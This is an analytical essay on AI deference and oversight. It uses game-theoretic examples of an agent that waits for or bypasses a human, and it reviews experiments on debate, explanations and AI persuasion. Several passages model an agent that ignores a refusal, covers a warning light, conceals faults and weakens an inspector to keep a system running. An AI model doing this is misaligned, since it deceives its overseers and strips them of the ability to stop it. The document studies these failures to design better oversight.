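If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The human still refuses on version 1.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best they can do without communicating, so an assistant that pursues only the human's goals will sometimes bypass a rational human.

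Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without doing worse if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. The assistant never needs to wait if it already knows everything relevant that the human knows. Giving the human more information, or the assistant less, does not necessarily make the assistant wait more often.

The first case adds a version 1.1 and changes the payoffs. If the human sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2, the assistant always waits, and the expected payoff is 1. If the human sees the full version number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. The extra information lets the human and assistant run the code in every case except the worst one, but only if the assistant sometimes acts alone.

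In the second case, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. When the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks permission unless there are many, and the expected payoff is 11/6. When it cannot tell "some" from "many", it defers less, asking only if there are few, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3.

Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human may be objectionable even if it gives them a higher payoff, because the payoff is whatever the players act to maximise and may not capture everything the human cares about. For example, the human may also want to be asked before a program runs on their computer, and the payoff table would not include that wish.

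### Whether more communication restores deference

In the file example, the assistant can solve the problem by saying what kind of code it has. The human can then agree in just the two good cases, and the payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can report everything it has observed, there is a best policy under which it always waits. But if instead the human can tell the assistant everything, there is a best policy under which the assistant never waits.

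Partial communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that makes one of three observations, two rare and one common. If it cannot send messages, it always waits for the human. If it can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell the human which rare observation it has made, and acts alone on the common one. With three messages, it can report every observation, and it again always waits. The assistant with two messages waits only when it makes a rare observation, so it can be made to wait arbitrarily seldom by making those observations rarer.

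(Their printed numbers don't quite prove this. With two messages, the assistant could use one message for the first rare observation and the other for both remaining observations, and always wait. This gives 39/4, exactly as much as acting alone on the common observation. Raising the smallest positive payoff for the common observation by half breaks the tie in favour of acting alone, and leaves the assistant waiting every time when it has one message or three.)

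So far, the human has drawn the right conclusion from the assistant's waiting. Garber and colleagues also consider people who judge only by what they see, and find that giving such a person more information can lower the payoff. The assistant could then have an incentive to keep that person less informed.

The hidden-fault example shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent stops the system when it sees a fault, and otherwise asks permission to run. A human with no other information estimates that running is worth 0.45, so they agree, and their expected utility is 0.95. Now add a warning light that comes on whenever there is a fault, and also in 10% of healthy systems. When it is lit, the probability of a fault is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%, and running seems to be worth about −2.8. The human then refuses, although the agent would not have asked if there were a fault. Their expected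 utility falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

An agent that pursues the human's utility can recover the missing 0.095 by ignoring the refusal or by covering the light. It could also explain itself, but that would work only if the human believed it. If the agent's judgment is perfect, the human benefits from the covered light. But if the agent unknowingly misses half of all faults, covering the light gives the human 0.95 − 0.025 × 10 = 0.70, compared with 0.855 if the light is left in view.

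## Informing the human through sources the agent does not control

If the agent cannot cover the warning light, the light informs the human whatever the agent's objective is. This suggests a repair that leaves the agent's incentives alone and gives the human other ways to find out about faults and plans. Carey and Everitt name three: debates between AI advisers, explanations of the agent's plans, and interpretability tools. (The calculations that follow are original, except where they come from a named source.)

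### What each source adds to the human's information

Each source adds a variable to i, the information on which the human bases the request. How useful the source is to the human depends on what causes that variable.

In the debate method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. In the hidden-fault example, the human would read one adviser's case that the system is safe and another's case that it has a fault. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If so, the transcript will contain information about the fault even when the agent's own report does not.

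An interpretability tool adds a measurement of the agent's internal workings. It might show that the agent has registered a fault despite reporting "safe". The agent does not choose this measurement the way it chooses the wording of a report.

An explanation adds a description of what the agent will do and what will result, which the human who never heard about the harmful plan lacked. But the explanation is another report written by the agent, so the agent can leave things out. It is an independent source only to the extent that someone else can check it.

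New information also raises the standard the human must meet. With a fault probability of 0.05, an uninformed human can let the system run without a lapse. Suppose they now see a light that comes on exactly when there is a fault, but they ignore it. Their expected utility stays at 0.45, but they now lapse 5% of the time. A new source therefore helps only if people respond to it well. Even a human who responds perfectly may gain nothing if the agent adjusts to the new source.

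### An inspector who catches some of the faults

In this example, an inspector represents any source the agent does not control. The probability of a fault is 0.2. The constrained agent is rewarded for running but has to keep the human vigilant. Without an inspector, it conceals 40% of faults, and the human's payoff is 0.

Suppose there are many equally likely kinds of fault, so that the agent can conceal almost any share c of them. The inspector independently catches a share r of each kind, never raises a false alarm, and tells the human. The human stops the system if either the agent or the inspector reports a fault. The result then follows in five steps:

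1. The agent conceals a fault on 0.2c of all occasions.
2. The inspector misses a share 1 − r of these faults, so the system runs with a fault on 0.2c(1 − r) of occasions.
3. The human gets +1 on the 80% of occasions without a fault and −10 whenever the system runs with one, so E[U] = 0.8 − 2c(1 − r).
4. When neither the agent nor the inspector reports a fault, a vigilant human may let the system run only if this figure is at least 0. The agent can therefore conceal at most c = 0.4/(1 − r).
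5. Concealing more faults keeps the system running longer, so the agent conceals as many as it can. If r is at most 0.6, that is 0.4/(1 − r), and the human gets 0. If r is above 0.6, the agent can conceal every fault, and the human gets 0.8 − 2(1 − r).

| Share of faults the inspector catches (r) | Share the agent conceals | How often the system runs | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
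| 0 | 40% | 88% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 88% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 88% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 84% | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 82% | 0.6 |

An inspector who catches half of all faults leaves the human and the agent no better or worse off, because the agent conceals 80% of faults instead of 40%. If the inspection takes any resources, the human ends up worse off. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) cites a similar finding from economic models of persuasion, in which a receiver's ability to acquire extra information after hearing from the sender can harm them both.

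How good the inspector has to be depends on the danger. If a fault has probability p and causes a loss of ℓ, the human starts to benefit when r exceeds

1 − (1 − p)/(pℓ).

With p = 0.2 and a loss of 100 instead of 10, the inspector has to catch more than 96% of faults to help. With p = 0.05 and a loss of 10, the threshold is below zero, so any inspector helps. The agent could already conceal every fault in that case, so it cannot conceal more, and the human gets 0.45 + 0.5r.

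### If the agent does not know the inspector, or can affect the inspection

The calculation assumes an agent that optimises perfectly, knows r and cannot affect the inspector. The first two assumptions make the result worse for the human. If the agent concealed 40% of faults regardless of the inspector, the human would get 0.8r, or 0.4 from an inspector who catches half. The human would get the same if the agent did not know about the inspector. A secret inspector can therefore be worth much more than one the agent expects.

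The agent's ignorance can also harm the human. Suppose the agent and the human both believe that the inspector catches 50% of faults, but it actually catches 20%. The agent conceals 80% of faults, the human lets the system run, and the human's expected utility is 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.48.

The human's private information may not stay secret if the agent sees which systems the human stops. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a sender facing someone who has a private source of information. Its example is an online marketplace whose customers read reviews elsewhere. The marketplace knows the quality of each product and sees whether the customer buys, but never sees the reviews.

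The algorithm tries different ways of disclosing information and records how people's decisions change. It uses these changes to estimate what the private source reveals, then settles on a disclosure policy that accounts for that source. Over T rounds, its total shortfall against a sender who knew the source from the start grows roughly as T^(3/4) at most, so the bound on the average shortfall per round halves each time the number of rounds grows about sixteenfold. Learning is slow, and calculating the final policy can take exponential time, but secrecy alone gives no lasting protection in this model. The model assumes that the private source stays the same throughout, so a human who kept changing inspectors would be harder to learn about.

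The third assumption protects the human. Suppose the agent can make faults harder to detect, so that an inspector who would have caught 80% of them catches only 60%. The human's expected utility falls from 0.4 to 0, while the system runs 88% of the time instead of 84%. An agent rewarded when the system runs therefore has a reason to interfere with a good inspector, but not with one who catches 60% or less, because the agent can already do as well as the constraint allows.

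### Whether debate helps human judges

In the calculation, the human understands the inspector's findings perfectly. In debate, a person has to weigh two opposing arguments instead of receiving such findings. Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be right or wrong.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested both methods on questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judges could not. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, to judge claims about COVID-19. The participants completed 448 sessions of each kind, with GPT-4o as the adviser or debaters.

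*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison. It covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and its five human experiments together had 507 participants. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words, and each participant in the single-judge experiments read one debate or consulted one adviser.

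| Experiment | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advisers | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI advisers | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues, before and after | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In both recent experiments, debate improved people's judgment and a single adviser did not. When the single adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the right one, only 49% of them still gave the right answer at the end.

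Debate improves judges' accuracy, but only modestly. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken general belief, which helps explain why their starting accuracy was below 50%. After the debate, the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining several judges' answers, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further.

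Participants' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% of their judgments were correct. But these made up little more than a quarter of all judgments, so a supervisor who let the system run only when they were that confident would stop it most of the time.

Having an opponent argue back also does not cancel out the effect of rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias in human judgment, such as making its case longer, adding jargon, using fallacies or taking advantage of first impressions. The evidence in the story stayed the same.

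These techniques moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to show whether any single technique worked. Only 30% of participants could tell which side was using one, and they were less likely than the others to pick that side. The 8.6-point average may overstate the effect of an arbitrary rhetorical technique, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one AI judge.

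Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because there were only four stories and the truthful side spoke first in the same two throughout. Those two may have been easier.

### Explanations and persuasion

There is less evidence on explanations. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate its own answers. The guidance gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

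Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people for another experiment, in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This again brought no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on questions that the model had got wrong. A supervisor most needs help with those questions, so an average over all questions may hide part of the benefit. None of these experiments gave people an interpretability tool.

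Someone who relies on an agent's explanation also has to contend with how persuasive AI systems have become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position before and after a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

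| Human persuaders | Shift in attitudes, compared with the control | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, most of the change in attitudes had faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for those who had talked to an AI. This fading does little to protect a supervisor who has to decide about shutdown soon after the conversation.

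The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the experimenters held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across conditions, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

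Limiting the length and speed of an agent's explanations may make them less persuasive without making them less true, but a short explanation can still omit a fault the human needs to know about.

### Why good verdicts are not yet vigilance

None of these experiments measures vigilance about shutdown, which depends on what a particular agent will do. In the debate experiments, participants judge which of two answers is right, and their decisions do not affect what an AI system does next. Hackenburg and colleagues measure attitudes and donations, which have no correct answer.

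The debate experiments also count both kinds of mistake equally, whereas vigilance forbids only the failure to stop, and the two mistakes have different costs. In the hidden-fault example with a fault probability of 0.2, suppose a supervisor judges healthy and faulty systems with the same accuracy, a, and acts on each verdict. Their expected utility is

0.8a − 2(1 − a) = 2.8a − 2.

This is positive only if a is above about 71%. The accuracies that Carro and colleagues report for their groups of human judges are all too low, as is the 70.1% in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. At those accuracies, the supervisor would do better to stop the system every time. The 84% that judges achieved with human debaters would give a value of about 0.35. Accuracy on trivia or detective stories may not carry over to faults in machines, so these figures show only how demanding the task is.

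A direct test would put people in charge of a simulated agent with a stop button and the payoffs of +1, −10 and 0. Because the experimenters would set the agent's policy, they could calculate when the available information called for a stop and count how often people failed to press the button. They could then add a debate, an explanation or an interpretability tool and see whether people missed fewer of these stops, and whether they simply stopped the agent more often overall.

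### Advisers that are themselves agents

An AI adviser may influence the human just as the original agent can. A debater rewarded for winning has an instrumental control incentive on the judge's verdict. Debate deliberately creates two such incentives and relies on them to oppose each other, with the truth giving one side the advantage. If a debater can gain more from rhetoric than from the truth, the human needs protection from the adviser too. Carro and colleagues mention work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy but also led the debaters to exploit the judge.

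Giving the human's job to another AI system does not obviously help. Debate did not consistently help Carro and colleagues' AI judges, and panels of identical judges tended to conform to the majority. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so mixing models made discussion helpful.

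One could also build a chain in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Engels and colleagues tested this idea in four games. Debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ability, but all four rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

When advisers are added, the question is therefore whether the human's evidence is independent, rather than the human's decision. The request should depend on what the advisers find, but their findings should depend on the facts, not on what the agent wants the human to believe. An adviser that is rewarded when the system runs fails this requirement, even if the agent never communicates with it.

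The advisers' mistakes also need to be independent of each other. Suppose two inspectors each catch 60% of faults, and the human gets 0 from relying on either one alone. If they miss faults independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%, and the human gets 0.48. If they are copies of one system and miss the same faults, together they catch only 60%, and the human still gets 0. Both debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments were instances of the same model, so they were evenly matched, but neither was likely to point out a fault that the model could not recognise.

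Interpretability tools avoid some of these problems because they need not have objectives of their own, but they can still lose their independence. If developers train an agent until a tool stops detecting lies, the training may favour agents whose lies the tool cannot detect. The tool then becomes less reliable even though it reports fewer lies.

A human who can check some of the evidence directly does not have to rely on advisers for everything. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This does not prove that looking for physical evidence made them more accurate. They also knew the evidence only through the debaters' accounts, whereas a warehouse manager could go and look at the machine.
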